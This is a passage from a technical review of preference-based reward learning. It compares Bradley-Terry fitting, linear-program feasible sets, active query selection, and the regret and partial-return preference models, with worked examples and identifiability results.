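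The equation for ties makes "equal" very strict. If the rater judges three parcels equal to two units of charge, $w_1$ has to be exactly 0.4. A tie on a slightly different trade would require a different value, and only weights of zero could satisfy both. People who call two options equal usually mean that they are close, which would be better expressed by a pair of inequalities that keep the difference in reward near zero.

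### What Bradley-Terry makes of the same answers

The Bradley-Terry loss has no minimum on the robot's two comparisons unless something limits the size of the weights. With weights of $c$ times (2, 3), each preferred segment scores $c$ higher than the segment it was compared with, and the total loss is $2\ln(1+e^{-c})$. This falls from 0.63 when $c$ is 1 to 0.013 when $c$ is 5 and 0.00009 when $c$ is 10.

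The same thing happens whenever some choice of weights gets every comparison strictly right, a condition statisticians call linear separability. *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression* (2018) notes that the fitting problem then has no optimal solution. The ratios between the weights still settle, however. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that as gradient descent increases the weights, their direction approaches the one with the maximum margin. The margin is the smallest gap in reward between a preferred and a rejected segment, divided by the length of the weight vector.

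The maximum-margin direction for the robot is (2, 3), the shortest weight vector that makes both gaps at least 1. The conditions are $2w_1 - w_2 \ge 1$ and $w_2 - w_1 \ge 1$. Adding them gives $w_1 \ge 2$, and the second condition then gives $w_2 \ge 3$, so no shorter vector satisfies both. When the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the weight on parcels is 0.4, the same value that remains feasible at the largest possible margin in the linear program.

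Gradient descent gets there slowly. Starting from weights of zero, its first step is in the direction (1, 0), the sum of the two differences. This puts all the weight on parcels and gets the comparison that favoured charge wrong. Later steps correct the mistake, but the length of the weight vector grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. Raising $c$ by 1 eventually takes about 2.7 times as many steps in total.

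Limiting the length of the weights gives the loss a minimum, and *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) shows that, as the limit rises, the best weights approach the same direction. But for any limit below about 0.98, the best-fitting weights get the comparison about charge wrong, even though much shorter vectors satisfy both comparisons. When gaps are small, the logistic curve is almost straight, so widening the first gap lowers the loss more than reversing the second raises it. Kim and colleagues use a similar effect in a theoretical example where fitting picks the wrong action.

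The size of the difference also affects the Bradley-Terry answer but not the half-space. If the first difference were (4, −2) instead of (2, −1), it would rule out the same weights, but the maximum-margin direction would move to (3, 5), which gives parcels a weight of 0.375.

The growth in the weights matters when training balances the learned reward against something else, such as the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point, because a larger reward makes the penalty relatively weaker. If a policy only maximises the learned reward, the growth doesn't matter, since multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves its optimal policies unchanged.

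### Adding demonstrations

Kim and colleagues first build their feasible set from demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert, and then add comparisons. The set is meant to contain every reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal or nearly so. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described such sets with linear programs in 2000. Kim and colleagues work from recordings alone, without knowing the transition probabilities, and keep the set convex.

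The derivation uses the fact that finding an optimal policy is itself a linear program. A policy's occupancy measure $d(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time it spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The policy's expected total reward, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, is the sum of $r(s,a)\,d(s,a)$ over all states and actions. An optimal policy's occupancy measure maximises this sum over all occupancy measures possible in the environment.

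Every linear program has a companion, called its dual, that bounds how good a solution can be. In this case, the companion assigns each state a number $v(s)$ such that

$$v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s') \quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

where $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$. No policy can earn more than $v(s)$ from state $s$, because $v(s)$ covers the immediate reward of every action plus everything that could follow. If the expert earns exactly as much as this bound allows, the expert must be optimal. Conversely, the theory of linear programming guarantees that such a $v$ exists whenever the expert is optimal.

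The feasible set therefore contains every reward for which some $v$ satisfies the inequalities above and also

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu_0(s)\,v(s) - \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d_e(s,a) \le \epsilon_g$$

where $\mu_0$ gives the probability of starting in each state and $d_e$ is the expert's occupancy measure. All rewards must lie between −1 and 1. An $\epsilon_g$ of 0 requires the expert to be optimal, and a positive value allows near-optimal experts. The rewards and the values are both unknown, but they never multiply each other, so all the conditions are linear.

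The simplest case has one state and two actions, with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, and an expert who always takes the first. The inequalities require $(1-\gamma)v$ to be at least as large as both rewards. When $\epsilon_g = 0$, the other condition makes $(1-\gamma)v$ equal to $r_1$. Together, these conditions reduce to $r_1 \ge r_2$, which is all that anyone could conclude from the expert's choice.

With real recordings, the method estimates the occupancy measure and the transitions by counting, and loosens the conditions to allow for errors in the counts. Each comparison then adds a constraint that the rejected segment may outscore the preferred one by at most a tolerance $\epsilon_r$. These constraints apply to the same rewards, so the combined set is the overlap between the set from demonstrations and the set from comparisons. A negative $\epsilon_r$ requires the preferred segment to outscore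 the rejected one by a margin, and Kim and colleagues use −0.01 when they test the method on comparisons alone.

### Picking one reward from the set

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, so it always belongs to the set of rewards derived from demonstrations. It also satisfies the comparisons unless $\epsilon_r$ is negative. It is useless for training because a robot acting at random would score as well as the expert. Other rewards have a milder form of this problem, where the expert's action ties with a worse one.

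Kim and colleagues deal with this by choosing the feasible reward that gives the expert the largest advantage over a deliberately poor policy, such as picking actions at random. In the two-action case, this selects rewards of 1 and −1. Another option is to require a strict gap between the segments in each comparison. They also suggest asking raters for a number between −1 and 1 and requiring a gap proportional to it, so that the gap for a rating of 0.8 is four times the gap for 0.2. But if the required gaps are too large, no reward can satisfy them all.

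Neither paper has a principled rule for picking the final reward from comparisons alone. Kim and colleagues give the solver a dummy objective in their experiment, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that their solution need not be unique. Linear programming software often returns a corner of the feasible set. For the robot, the corners are at $w_1$ values near 1/3 and 1/2. At 1/3, the robot gives up three parcels to save two units of charge, but at 1/2 it doesn't. A central choice, such as the maximum-margin value of 0.4 or the midpoint of 0.417, limits how wrong the answer can be, and asking another question narrows the feasible set.

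### Choosing the next question

A comparison adds no information if every feasible reward ranks the pair the same way. EARS therefore looks for pairs that feasible rewards rank differently. For each candidate pair, it solves two linear programs to find the lowest and highest gaps, $\ell$ and $u$, that feasible weights can produce. If $\ell$ and $u$ have the same sign, the score is 0. Otherwise, the score is $u-\ell$. EARS then asks about the pair with the highest score.

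Suppose a question offers the robot's rater three more parcels for two fewer units of charge. The difference is (3, −2), and the gap is $5w_1-2$. The gap runs from −0.33 to 0.5 over the feasible range, so the score is 0.83. It is zero when $w_1$ is 0.4, so the answer will narrow the range to either 0.333–0.4 or 0.4–0.5. A question with a difference of (1, −3) scores 0, because one parcel isn't worth three units of charge even when $w_1$ is 1/2.

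The disagreement score rewards large differences as well as informative ones. A question with a difference of (20, −11) scores 5.17, six times as much as (3, −2), but it splits the range at 0.355. If all values in the range are equally likely, the answer will rule out only 13% of it most of the time. The feature ranges in EARS limit the size of differences, but a lopsided question can still score higher than a balanced one.

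Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, aim for the middle of the feasible set instead. Their method treats the search for weights as a cutting-plane problem, a long-studied type of problem in which each answer slices off part of a region:

1. Start with a box that contains all the weights under consideration.
2. Find a central point of the region that remains. One choice is the analytic centre, which maximises the product of the distances to all the boundaries.
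3. Make up two trajectories that score equally under the weights at that point.
4. Ask the rater which is better, and discard the weights that disagree.
5. Repeat until the region is small enough.

When the only boundaries are the two ends of the robot's range, the analytic centre is 5/12. The corresponding question is whether to trade seven parcels for five units of charge. If each answer halves the range, five answers reduce its width from 0.167 to about 0.005.

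The number of questions grows at most in proportion to $n\log\kappa$, where $n$ is the number of features, $\kappa = nR/\epsilon$, $R$ is the radius of the starting box and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error in the weights. With ten features, a radius of 1 and an error of 0.01, $\kappa$ is 1,000. Cutting the error to 0.001 raises $\kappa$ to 10,000 but increases the bound by only a third. Shi and Knox expect the analytic centre to be good enough for most tasks because they expect few features. If answers are very hard to get, they recommend the volumetric centre, which is harder to describe but tends to remove more of the region with each cut.

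Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, show that a learner that picks its own questions gains at most one bit per answer on average, which happens when each question cuts the possibilities exactly in half. If all values in the range are equally likely, the (3, −2) question is worth about 0.97 bits and the (20, −11) question about 0.55. Getting close to the true weights takes a number of bits that grows at least linearly with the number of features, so the number of questions must also grow at least linearly, however well the learner chooses them. Someone who already knows the right weights can do better by choosing comparisons that rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities.

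Choosing questions by how much of the space of possible rewards they cut away predates both methods. In 2017, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues selected the question expected to remove the most volume from a probability distribution over reward weights. Later researchers found that this rule can select degenerate questions, and preferred to use expected information gain. Shi and Knox calculate their cuts directly instead of estimating the removed volume from samples.

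Asking for a richer answer is another way to learn more from each question. Wilde and colleagues gave people a slider that runs from a strong preference for one trajectory to a strong preference for the other. If people place it without error, an answer at the end of the slider gives a tighter half-space than a plain choice. An answer in between gives an equation, because the gap in reward must be proportional to the slider's position. If the robot's rater had set the slider to the same intermediate position for both comparisons, the two gaps would have to be equal, which happens only when $w_1$ is 0.4. Two answers would therefore have been enough to determine $w_1$.

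### When comparisons contradict each other

All of these methods are vulnerable to wrong answers. Even a rater who makes a mistake only once in a hundred comparisons has less than a 1% chance of getting 500 in a row right.

The robot's segment A has three parcels and one unit of charge, B has one parcel and two units, and C has two parcels and one unit. Preferring A to B gives the difference (2, −1), and preferring B to C gives (−1, 1), as before. If the rater then compares C with A and clicks on C by mistake, the difference is (−1, 0), which requires $w_1$ to be at most 0. The first two preferences require $w_1$ to be between 1/3 and 1/2, so the feasible set is empty.

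The three answers form a cycle, and every cycle has the same effect whatever the features are:

$$(A-B)+(B-C)+(C-A)=0$$

The differences sum to zero, so under any weights the three gaps also sum to zero and can't all be positive. Without a margin, the gaps can all be zero, but in this case only if both weights are zero. With more features, some other weights may also satisfy the constraints, but only if they score A, B and C equally.

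Shi and Knox say that their method can't run into such conflicts. Each question cuts through the inside of the feasible region, so some weights remain whichever answer the rater gives, and no question covers something that earlier answers have settled. But this also means that mistakes go undetected. Suppose the rater's true $w_1$ is 0.45, and they answer the (3, −2) question wrongly. The range becomes 0.333–0.4, which excludes the true value. Each later question splits the remaining range, the rater correctly answers that $w_1$ is higher, and the range narrows toward 0.4 without any contradiction. An empty set would at least have revealed that something was wrong. Asking some questions twice would help, but the method would then no longer use the minimal number of questions.

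The usual repair for an empty set is to let the reward violate some comparisons. Kim and colleagues use the same tolerance $\epsilon_r$ for every comparison. If the robot's weights must still be non-negative and sum to 1, the cycle becomes feasible when the tolerance reaches 0.25, and the only solution at that tolerance is $w_1 = 0.25$. This makes a unit of charge worth three parcels, which contradicts the rater's correct choice of A over B. Because the tolerance also applies to the correct comparisons, a single mistake has moved the solution outside the range they allowed.

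Slack variables relax the constraints more selectively, because each comparison has its own and the program minimises their total. With no margin, the optimal solution for the cycle has a $w_1$ of 1/3. It uses slack only for the mistaken answer and satisfies both correct ones, although the mistake still pushes $w_1$ to the edge of its range. If the data contained the mistaken answer four times, the optimal $w_1$ would be 0, so the solution again depends on how often each answer appears.

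Minimising total slack introduces an error model that penalises each violation in proportion to its size. The Bradley-Terry loss does almost the same for large violations, rising by nearly 1 for each extra unit of gap in the wrong direction. But slack is zero once a comparison clears its margin, while the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The zero reward also returns as an optimal solution for the cycle if the weights have an upper bound but no fixed sum. The gaps around the cycle always sum to zero, so no other weights can achieve less total slack. Bradley-Terry fitting also gives weights of zero for this cycle.

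The constraint approach needs no error curve, which helps when raters are consistent, because their answers would send Bradley-Terry weights to infinity. When raters make random errors, someone has to choose the tolerance $\epsilon_r$. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a large value and lowering it until the set of feasible rewards becomes trivial or empty. They also suggest using knowledge of how raters choose, but this reintroduces a preference model.

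Wilde and colleagues define the feasible set for error-free users but replace it with a probability distribution for real users because, in their experience, people are often unsure or care about something that isn't among the robot's features. When a language model labels the pairs, EARS queries it three times about each pair and takes the majority answer, which removes only random errors.

More data makes the problem worse when all comparisons share one tolerance. A rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks the wrong segment about 0.7% of the time when the true gap is 5, so a thousand such comparisons will contain about seven mistakes. The true reward then stays feasible only if the tolerance is at least 5, but that tolerance also allows rewards that reverse any of the correct answers by up to 5. Larger datasets contain mistakes at even larger gaps, which require a larger tolerance.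 Bradley-Terry fitting instead uses such mistakes to estimate the gaps.

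## What each approach can recover in theory

What a method can recover depends on the score that raters use to make comparisons and on whether they make errors. Errors can leave no reward function that satisfies every comparison, but they are sometimes the only evidence of how much one reward exceeds another. Most theorems on the subject assume unlimited data, so any remaining uncertainty comes from the kind of comparisons, not their number.

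### Why regret identifies the best policies

Knox and colleagues define identifiability using an imaginary dataset that contains every possible pair of segments of a fixed length, each repeated infinitely many times. A preference model generates the labels from a true reward and discount factor. A learner then chooses any reward and discount factor that minimise the cross-entropy loss under the same preference model. The model is identifiable if, for every task and segment length, this choice always gives the same set of optimal policies as the true reward and discount factor, though the learned reward may differ from the true one.

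Their proof that the regret model is identifiable has four steps:

1. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when the learned reward predicts the true probability of every choice. The learned and true rewards therefore agree on which segment in each pair has less regret.
2. If they agree on every pair, they put all the segments in the same order.
3. Regret can't go below 0, and a segment reaches 0 only if every decision in it is optimal. The segments at the top of the order are therefore exactly the optimal ones, under both rewards.
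4. Every optimal action appears in one of these top segments, because an agent can start with that action and continue optimally. The top segments therefore reveal all the optimal actions in every state, and a policy is optimal if it uses only those.

The proof assumes that raters pick the segment with less regret more than half the time and split evenly when regrets are equal. Logistic and noiseless preferences both satisfy this assumption. The proof also depends on regret having a fixed minimum of 0. Partial return has no comparable value that identifies optimal decisions, since the segment with the most reward may contain bad decisions and a segment of optimal decisions may collect very little reward.

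### Trips of different lengths and unknown discount factors

In many tasks, an agent's decisions affect how long the task lasts. The warehouse robot gets −1 for every move until it docks. Adding 2 to every reward makes each move worth +1, so the best policy becomes never to dock. But in a comparison between two clips of three moves each, both partial returns rise by 6, so the gap between them and the preference probabilities stay the same. Even unlimited comparisons of this kind from a rater with logistic errors therefore can't show whether the robot should dock. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers so often force their tasks to have a fixed length.

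The added constant does change regret. With a reward of +1 per move and a discount factor of 0.9, moving forever is worth 10, while docking from an adjacent square is worth 1. Docking therefore has a regret of 9, so the regret model predicts that nearly everyone will prefer clips of the robot avoiding its dock. Real preferences for docking would rule this reward out.

The problem for partial return comes from comparing only clips of equal length. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) let raters compare clips of any length, including a single step with an empty clip. They prove that if raters' errors follow a logistic curve of known steepness, the choice probabilities determine the reward of every possible step. For example, a rater would choose a step over an empty clip 27% of the time if the step's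 reward is −1, and 73% of the time if it is +1. It is less clear how a person would judge an empty clip.

Under the partial return model, the discount factor also can't be recovered from segments that are one step long, because the formula multiplies the first step's reward by the discount factor to the power of 0, which is 1. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 4 now or 10 three steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 7.29 now, so waiting is better, but with a factor of 0.7 it is worth only 3.43, so the agent should take the 4. Both rewards can be recovered exactly from single-step segments without showing which choice is better. Under the regret model, a segment in which the agent takes the 4 has a regret of 3.29 if the discount factor is 0.9 and 0 if it is 0.7.

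Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known systems for tuning language models use one-step segments. But when the task ends after a single response, there are no later rewards to discount, so the failure matters only for longer conversations. Developers can also avoid it by fixing the discount factor in advance, as Skalse and colleagues do in their theorems.

### The gamble

The partial return model's third failure occurs when raters make no errors. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent chooses once between a safe action that gives a reward of 0 and a risky one that gives either a win or −10, with equal chances. The risky action is better if the win is 11, because its average reward is 0.5, but worse if the win is 9, because its average reward is −0.5.

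The three clips to compare show a win, a loss and the safe action. The table lists the choices each preference model predicts.

| How the rater chooses | Win of 11, so the gamble is best | Win of 9, so playing safe is best |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return, no errors | Win over safe, safe over loss | Win over safe, safe over loss |
| Partial return, logistic errors | Picks safe over win 0.002% of the time | Picks safe over win 0.012% of the time |
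| Regret, no errors | Win and loss tie, and both beat safe | Safe beats win and loss, which tie |
| Regret, logistic errors | Picks either gamble clip over safe 62% of the time | Picks either gamble clip over safe 38% of the time |

A noiseless rater who judges by partial return gives the same answers in both cases, so a learner can't tell from them whether to gamble. With logistic errors, the answers differ in principle. The rater wrongly prefers the safe clip to the win with a probability of about 0.00002 when the win is 11 and 0.0001 when it is 9. In 10,000 comparisons of this pair, the rater would make on average 0.2 mistakes in the first case and 1.2 in the second, so even this many comparisons often wouldn't be enough to tell the cases apart.

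A less reliable rater would be more informative. With the same logistic curve but rewards a tenth as large, the error rates would be 25% and 29%, and a thousand comparisons would usually be enough to distinguish them. Under the regret model, a majority vote over a hundred comparisons would almost always give the right answer. But this requires raters to prefer a clip of someone losing 10 to a clip of someone playing safe whenever the odds favoured the bet, which raters who judge by outcomes won't do. Deterministic regret, which doesn't remove the effect of luck, ranks the three clips in the same order as partial return and has the same weakness.

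Knox and colleagues also construct deterministic tasks where the noiseless failure occurs because clips are too short to show which choice is best. Suppose a robot can abandon its trip immediately for a penalty of 10, or leave through a corridor in two moves. If each move carries a penalty of 4, the corridor totals 8 and is the better choice. If each move carries a penalty of 6, the corridor totals 12 and the robot should give up. One-step clips can't distinguish these cases, because a single move has a smaller penalty than giving up in both. Two-step clips can, but they fail in the same way when the corridor takes three moves, and any fixed clip length fails for a long enough corridor.

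### Order and size

Economists call information about order alone ordinal, and information about the relative size of differences cardinal. An agent needs only the order to choose between guaranteed outcomes, but when outcomes are uncertain, it must also know whether a possible gain is large enough to make up for a possible loss. In the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, people reveal the relative size of differences in utility by choosing between lotteries. The regret model treats an action as a lottery, so it can identify the best action in the gamble even if raters make no errors.

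Skalse and colleagues find that noiseless comparisons of partial returns leave more doubt about the reward than noisy ones. The frequency of logistic errors depends on the gap between the two returns, so the size of the gap can be inferred from it. In some environments, noiseless comparisons still determine the reward up to its scale. In others, they stay the same under any change to the reward that preserves the order of the individual rewards and keeps zero at zero.

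The following limit on constraint-based methods is an inference from these results, not a published theorem. An inequality on partial returns carries only ordinal information, namely which segment scored higher. In the gamble, rewards of 11 and 9 for a win are both feasible, and further comparisons between the three clips cannot exclude either. Adding a margin doesn't help, because both rewards satisfy any margin up to 9. The linear program will still return a reward, but whether that reward favors gambling or playing safe will depend on how the solver picks a point from the feasible set.

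The exception is when someone can compose the segments freely. Suppose a rater compares an imaginary record of one win and one loss with a record of two safe plays. The totals are 1 and 0 if the win is 11, and −1 and 0 if it is 9, so one noiseless answer distinguishes the two cases. If the chance of winning were 30%, the imaginary record would need three wins and seven losses. The answers are still ordinal, but they compare sums, and enough different sums can narrow down the ratio between two rewards to any precision. Shi and Knox's method depends on this freedom because it invents trajectories to fit each question. Recorded clips of the gamble can't provide the answer, because the agent plays only once.

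Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example of a similar trade-off in language models, in which one model corrects a critical medical error on one prompt and another improves the style of answers to two prompts. The second model wins two comparisons to one, even if the medical correction matters hundreds of times more. They prove that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can pick the best available model in every such case.

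The Bradley-Terry formula avoids this result by assuming that people disagree less often about larger differences. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling error over the same response with one, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so the formula would treat the two improvements as equally important. They also note that preference datasets usually compare each pair only once, which gives no direct estimate of how often people would disagree.

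Their solution is to ask how much money people would pay for the better response. They collected over 25,000 such answers from five people, who reported that each answer took roughly 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. On pairs held back from training, a model trained on these amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. This test somewhat favours their method, because it scores both models on predicting amounts, and only one was trained on them. The amounts were also hypothetical.

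### Why regret inequalities don't form a linear program

Noiseless regret identifies the best policies, but we can't write each comparison as an inequality between regrets and solve them all with a linear program. The rewards that satisfy a regret inequality need not form a convex set, as in the earlier example of the robot choosing between parcels and battery charge.

The optimal value $V^*$ is the maximum of many weighted sums of rewards, one for each policy. A maximum of linear functions is convex, meaning that its value at the average of two reward functions is never higher than the average of its values at each. The optimal value of an action, $Q^*$, is convex for the same reason. Regret adds up the differences $V^*-Q^*$, and a difference between two convex functions need not be convex or concave, so regret need not be convex or concave in the reward function.

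The linear program that Kim and colleagues use for demonstrations avoids this difficulty because it only needs an upper bound on optimal values. Comparing segments by regret also requires a lower bound, because the program must establish that a better outcome was achievable before it can conclude that a segment fell short. An upper bound that is too high would make a better outcome seem achievable when it wasn't.

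One way around this is to guess which policy is optimal. Once the policy is fixed, its values are linear in the reward, and so are the conditions for it to be optimal. Each guess therefore gives a linear program, and the feasible set is the union of their solutions. With two actions per state, there are 1,024 policies to try for 10 states and about $10^{30}$ for 100 states. Regret inequalities determine the right decision, but they are much harder to solve exactly than partial return inequalities, which are easy to solve but can leave that decision undetermined.

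### Guarantees for the linear program

Kim and colleagues prove one guarantee for learning from demonstrations and another for comparisons. The demonstration theorem applies to any reward in their estimated feasible set. It assumes finitely many states and actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and $N$ independent recordings of the expert, each $H$ steps long. With probability at least $1-3\delta$, no policy in a comparison group outscores the expert under that reward by more than

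$$\epsilon = \epsilon_g + (1+B)\gamma^H + (1-\gamma^H)\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}} + B(1-\gamma^H)\sqrt{\tfrac{2|S||A|}{N}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}$$

Here $\epsilon_g$ is the tolerance for a near-optimal expert, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The comparison group contains policies that use each state-action pair at most $B$ times as often as the expert does. The second term comes from cutting the recordings short, and the last two come from estimating the expert's behaviour and the environment from a limited sample.

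The bound can be very loose. Kim and colleagues' experiments use 10 states, 2 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and 20-step recordings. They cover all policies by setting $B$ to 1 divided by the expert's smallest share of time on any state-action pair it visits. If the expert visits all 20 pairs, $B$ is at least 20, and the second term alone is about 7.5. On this scale, scores lie between −1 and 1, so two policies can differ by at most 2 and the bound guarantees nothing. Recordings of 105 steps would bring the second term below 0.1. Getting the last term below 0.1 would take nearly six million recordings when $\delta$ is 0.05.

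The theorem also requires that the other policies use only actions the expert sometimes took, which the paper's definition of the comparison group omits. Suppose there is one state, and the expert always takes the first of two actions. The method gives the second action a reward of 0 because it never appears in the recordings. With enough data and any positive $\epsilon_g$, a reward of −1 for the first action satisfies all the constraints, although the second action is then better. The exact feasible set, which requires knowing the environment, excludes this reward.

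For comparisons, the theorem concerns predictions. Take a reward that satisfies all $N_q$ comparisons with tolerance $\epsilon_r$, and a new comparison drawn from the same source. According to the theorem, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data,

$$P(\text{the new comparison violates the reward by at least } \epsilon_r) \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N_q}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

With 1,000 comparisons and $\delta$ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 3.9%. The theorem holds for any symmetric error curve that never falls as the gap grows.

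This proof has a gap because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a reward function chosen before seeing the comparisons, whereas the method fits the reward function to them. If a rater answers at random, which the conditions allow, and there are 1,000 comparisons but 2,000 state-action pairs, then unless some comparisons are redundant, some reward function will fit all 1,000 answers and get about half of the new ones wrong. A valid bound must grow with the number of reward values the method can adjust. The problem is smaller in a task with only 20 state-action pairs.

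Even predicting every comparison correctly wouldn't guarantee good decisions. In the gamble, when the true win is 11, a learned win of 9 predicts every noiseless comparison correctly, but the agent still makes the wrong choice. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their result for comparisons doesn't guarantee optimality.

### Where fitting fails and the linear program succeeds

Kim and colleagues give an example in which the linear program finds the best action and Bradley-Terry fitting doesn't. The example has one state and three actions, and a rater who makes no errors prefers the third action to the second and the second to the first. The data contain many comparisons of the first two actions, a few of the last two, and none of the first and third. The fitted rewards must sum to 0, and the length of the reward vector can't exceed 1.

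With 90 comparisons of the first pair and 10 of the second, the best-fitting rewards are about −0.80, 0.55 and 0.25, which ranks the second action highest even though the rater chose the third over it all ten times. The limit on length forces a trade-off between the two reward gaps, and widening the gap that accounts for 90 comparisons reduces the loss more. The linear program treats every comparison as a constraint, however rarely it occurs, so one comparison of the last two actions is enough to rank the third highest.

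A version of the fitting method that lowers its estimates for actions with little data also picks the wrong action. The best action appears in the fewest comparisons, so it receives the largest penalty.

The failure depends on both the lopsided data and the limit. Kim and colleagues prove that it occurs when the first pair is about 40 times as common as the second, but a ratio of 4.4 is enough to cause it. Raising the limit from 1 to 1.7 corrects the order in the 90-to-10 case, and with no limit the fit would eventually get every noiseless comparison right. The linear program works here only if the rater makes no errors and the tolerance is strictly negative, because a tolerance of 0, which the paper allows, permits a tie between the second and third actions. Because all three outcomes are certain, the example needs only ordinal information, which inequalities provide.

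### When comparisons fit the Bradley-Terry model

The guarantees for Bradley-Terry fitting assume that people's choices follow the formula for some set of scores. Pukdee and colleagues show that this is true of a dataset if the winning and losing responses to each prompt are drawn independently from two separate distributions. The score of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers.

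Suppose response A makes up 50% of winners and 20% of losers, while B makes up 30% of each. A's score is ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 and B's is ln(0.3/0.3) = 0, so the formula predicts that A beats B 71% of the time. Counting gives the same answer. A beats B in 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of sampled pairs and loses to B in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, so A wins 15/21 = 71% of the pairs that match the two.

Developers can arrange this independence by using one generator for good responses and another for bad ones. They violate it if they make each good response by editing a bad one, because the two are then matched. Pukdee and colleagues treat strong violations as a warning that the model may not fit. Such violations don't prove a poor fit, because dependent and independent draws can produce the same choice probabilities.

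When the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit people's preferences, the fitted probabilities depend on how often each pair is compared. Suppose people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, but A to C by only 4 to 1 instead of the 6 to 1 that the model requires. With equal numbers of comparisons, the fitted probabilities are 64%, 72.5% and 82.5%, against true values of 67%, 75% and 80%. If A and C are compared ten times as often as the other pairs, the fitted probabilities become 63%, 71% and 80.4%, which is nearly exact for A and C but worse for the other two pairs.

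More data doesn't remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues simulated two sets of choices with the same best-fitting scores, one that followed the formula and one that didn't. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the target for both sets, but the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the set that followed the formula and 6.6 for the set that didn't.

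A good fit to the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't show that people judge by partial return, because comparisons from raters who follow the regret model would also fit it perfectly, with negated regret as the score.

### What unlimited data can't settle

All of these identifiability theorems assume that raters choose in the way the learner believes they do, which Skalse and colleagues consider unlikely to hold exactly in practice. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows how badly reward recovery can fail when people's choices also reflect limited attention and default leanings toward one option. If 73% of people choose a longer answer, its reward may be higher by 1, or it may be lower by 1 and offset by a habit, worth 2, of choosing long answers. Both explanations predict the same choices, so no amount of this data can distinguish them. If a model includes such defaults without restricting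 them, any reward can fit the data under some set of defaults.

A similar problem arises when many people contribute comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that populations whose preferences differ greatly in strength can produce identical data. For instance, 60% may choose A over B because everyone's preference is mild, or because a mild majority outnumbers a minority for whom B matters a great deal. Bradley-Terry fitting can't distinguish these cases. If nothing keeps the policy close to its starting point, it assigns all its probability to the response with the highest average win rate.

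Identifiability also holds only in the environment where the comparisons were made. In the gamble, a win of 11 and a loss of 10 average 0.5, but so do a win of 1 and a loss of 0. Regret depends on the average, so raters who follow the regret model make the same choices in both cases, with or without errors. If the chance of winning then falls to 30%, the gamble is worth −3.7 with the original rewards and 0.3 with the alternative ones, so the best action differs. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when a data source reveals only the values of actions, and rewards may depend on an action's outcome, the learned reward can be essentially arbitrary wherever the new environment behaves differently. Noisy comparisons of partial returns over segments of all lengths avoid this problem and recover more than regret comparisons do, because they determine the reward of each outcome separately.

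Results that assume infinite data do not show how quickly a learner improves as it gets more data. Pukdee and colleagues find that the rate depends on how far apart the true scores are and on how well the comparisons connect the responses that matter at test time. The regret theorem also assumes that the learner can calculate regret exactly and search every possible reward, while the practical algorithm approximates regret with a limited set of policies.

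## Experiments with simulated raters

The theorems assume unlimited comparisons, but developers usually have hundreds or thousands. Researchers often test how much a method learns from that many by replacing the human rater with a program. They choose a true reward function, use it to label pairs of clips, and hide it from the learner. The learner fits a reward or a policy to the labels, and the researchers score the result against the true reward, which they wouldn't know if the raters were real people.

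A simulated rater needs a preference model, and the choice of model can decide the result. In one of the two clips, the warehouse robot makes two moves toward its dock, and in the other it makes two moves away. A simulated rater that uses regret picks the first clip 98% of the time. A learner that assumes partial return can only fit this by giving different rewards to moves whose true rewards are equal. If the rater uses partial return instead, the labels split evenly, and a learner that assumes regret will treat driving away from the dock as no worse than driving toward it. A method tested on labels from the preference model it assumes therefore has an advantage that it may not have with people.

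### One hundred grid worlds

Knox and colleagues gave each learner only labels generated by its own preference model. The experiment therefore measures how useful each kind of rater would be if people followed the model exactly, but it does not test which model describes people better.

The tasks were 100 random variants of the delivery game, in which a vehicle crosses a grid to reach a destination. The grids had between 15 and 150 squares. Up to 30% of a grid's squares ended the trip in failure, and up to 80% carried a penalty of 2, 5 or 10. Each move on plain road carried a penalty of 1. Each clip started on a random square and consisted of three random actions.

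For each number of comparisons, both learners were trained on the same pairs of clips. The labels were either noiseless or included logistic errors. Both learners used a logistic error model in either case, so the researchers didn't have to tune an extra setting. A learner can still fit noiseless labels by making its rewards larger.

To score a learned reward, Knox and colleagues computed the best policy for it and measured how much true reward that policy collected on average. They then rescaled the result so that a policy choosing actions at random scores 0 and an optimal policy scores 1. Suppose random driving collects −40 on average and optimal driving collects 20. A policy that collects 15 has closed 55 of the 60 points between them and scores 0.92. Knox and colleagues counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal. (Their printed formula divides by the optimal return alone, which would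 give the optimal policy in this example a score of 3. Since they also say that optimal policies score 1, the divisor should presumably be the difference between the optimal and random returns.)

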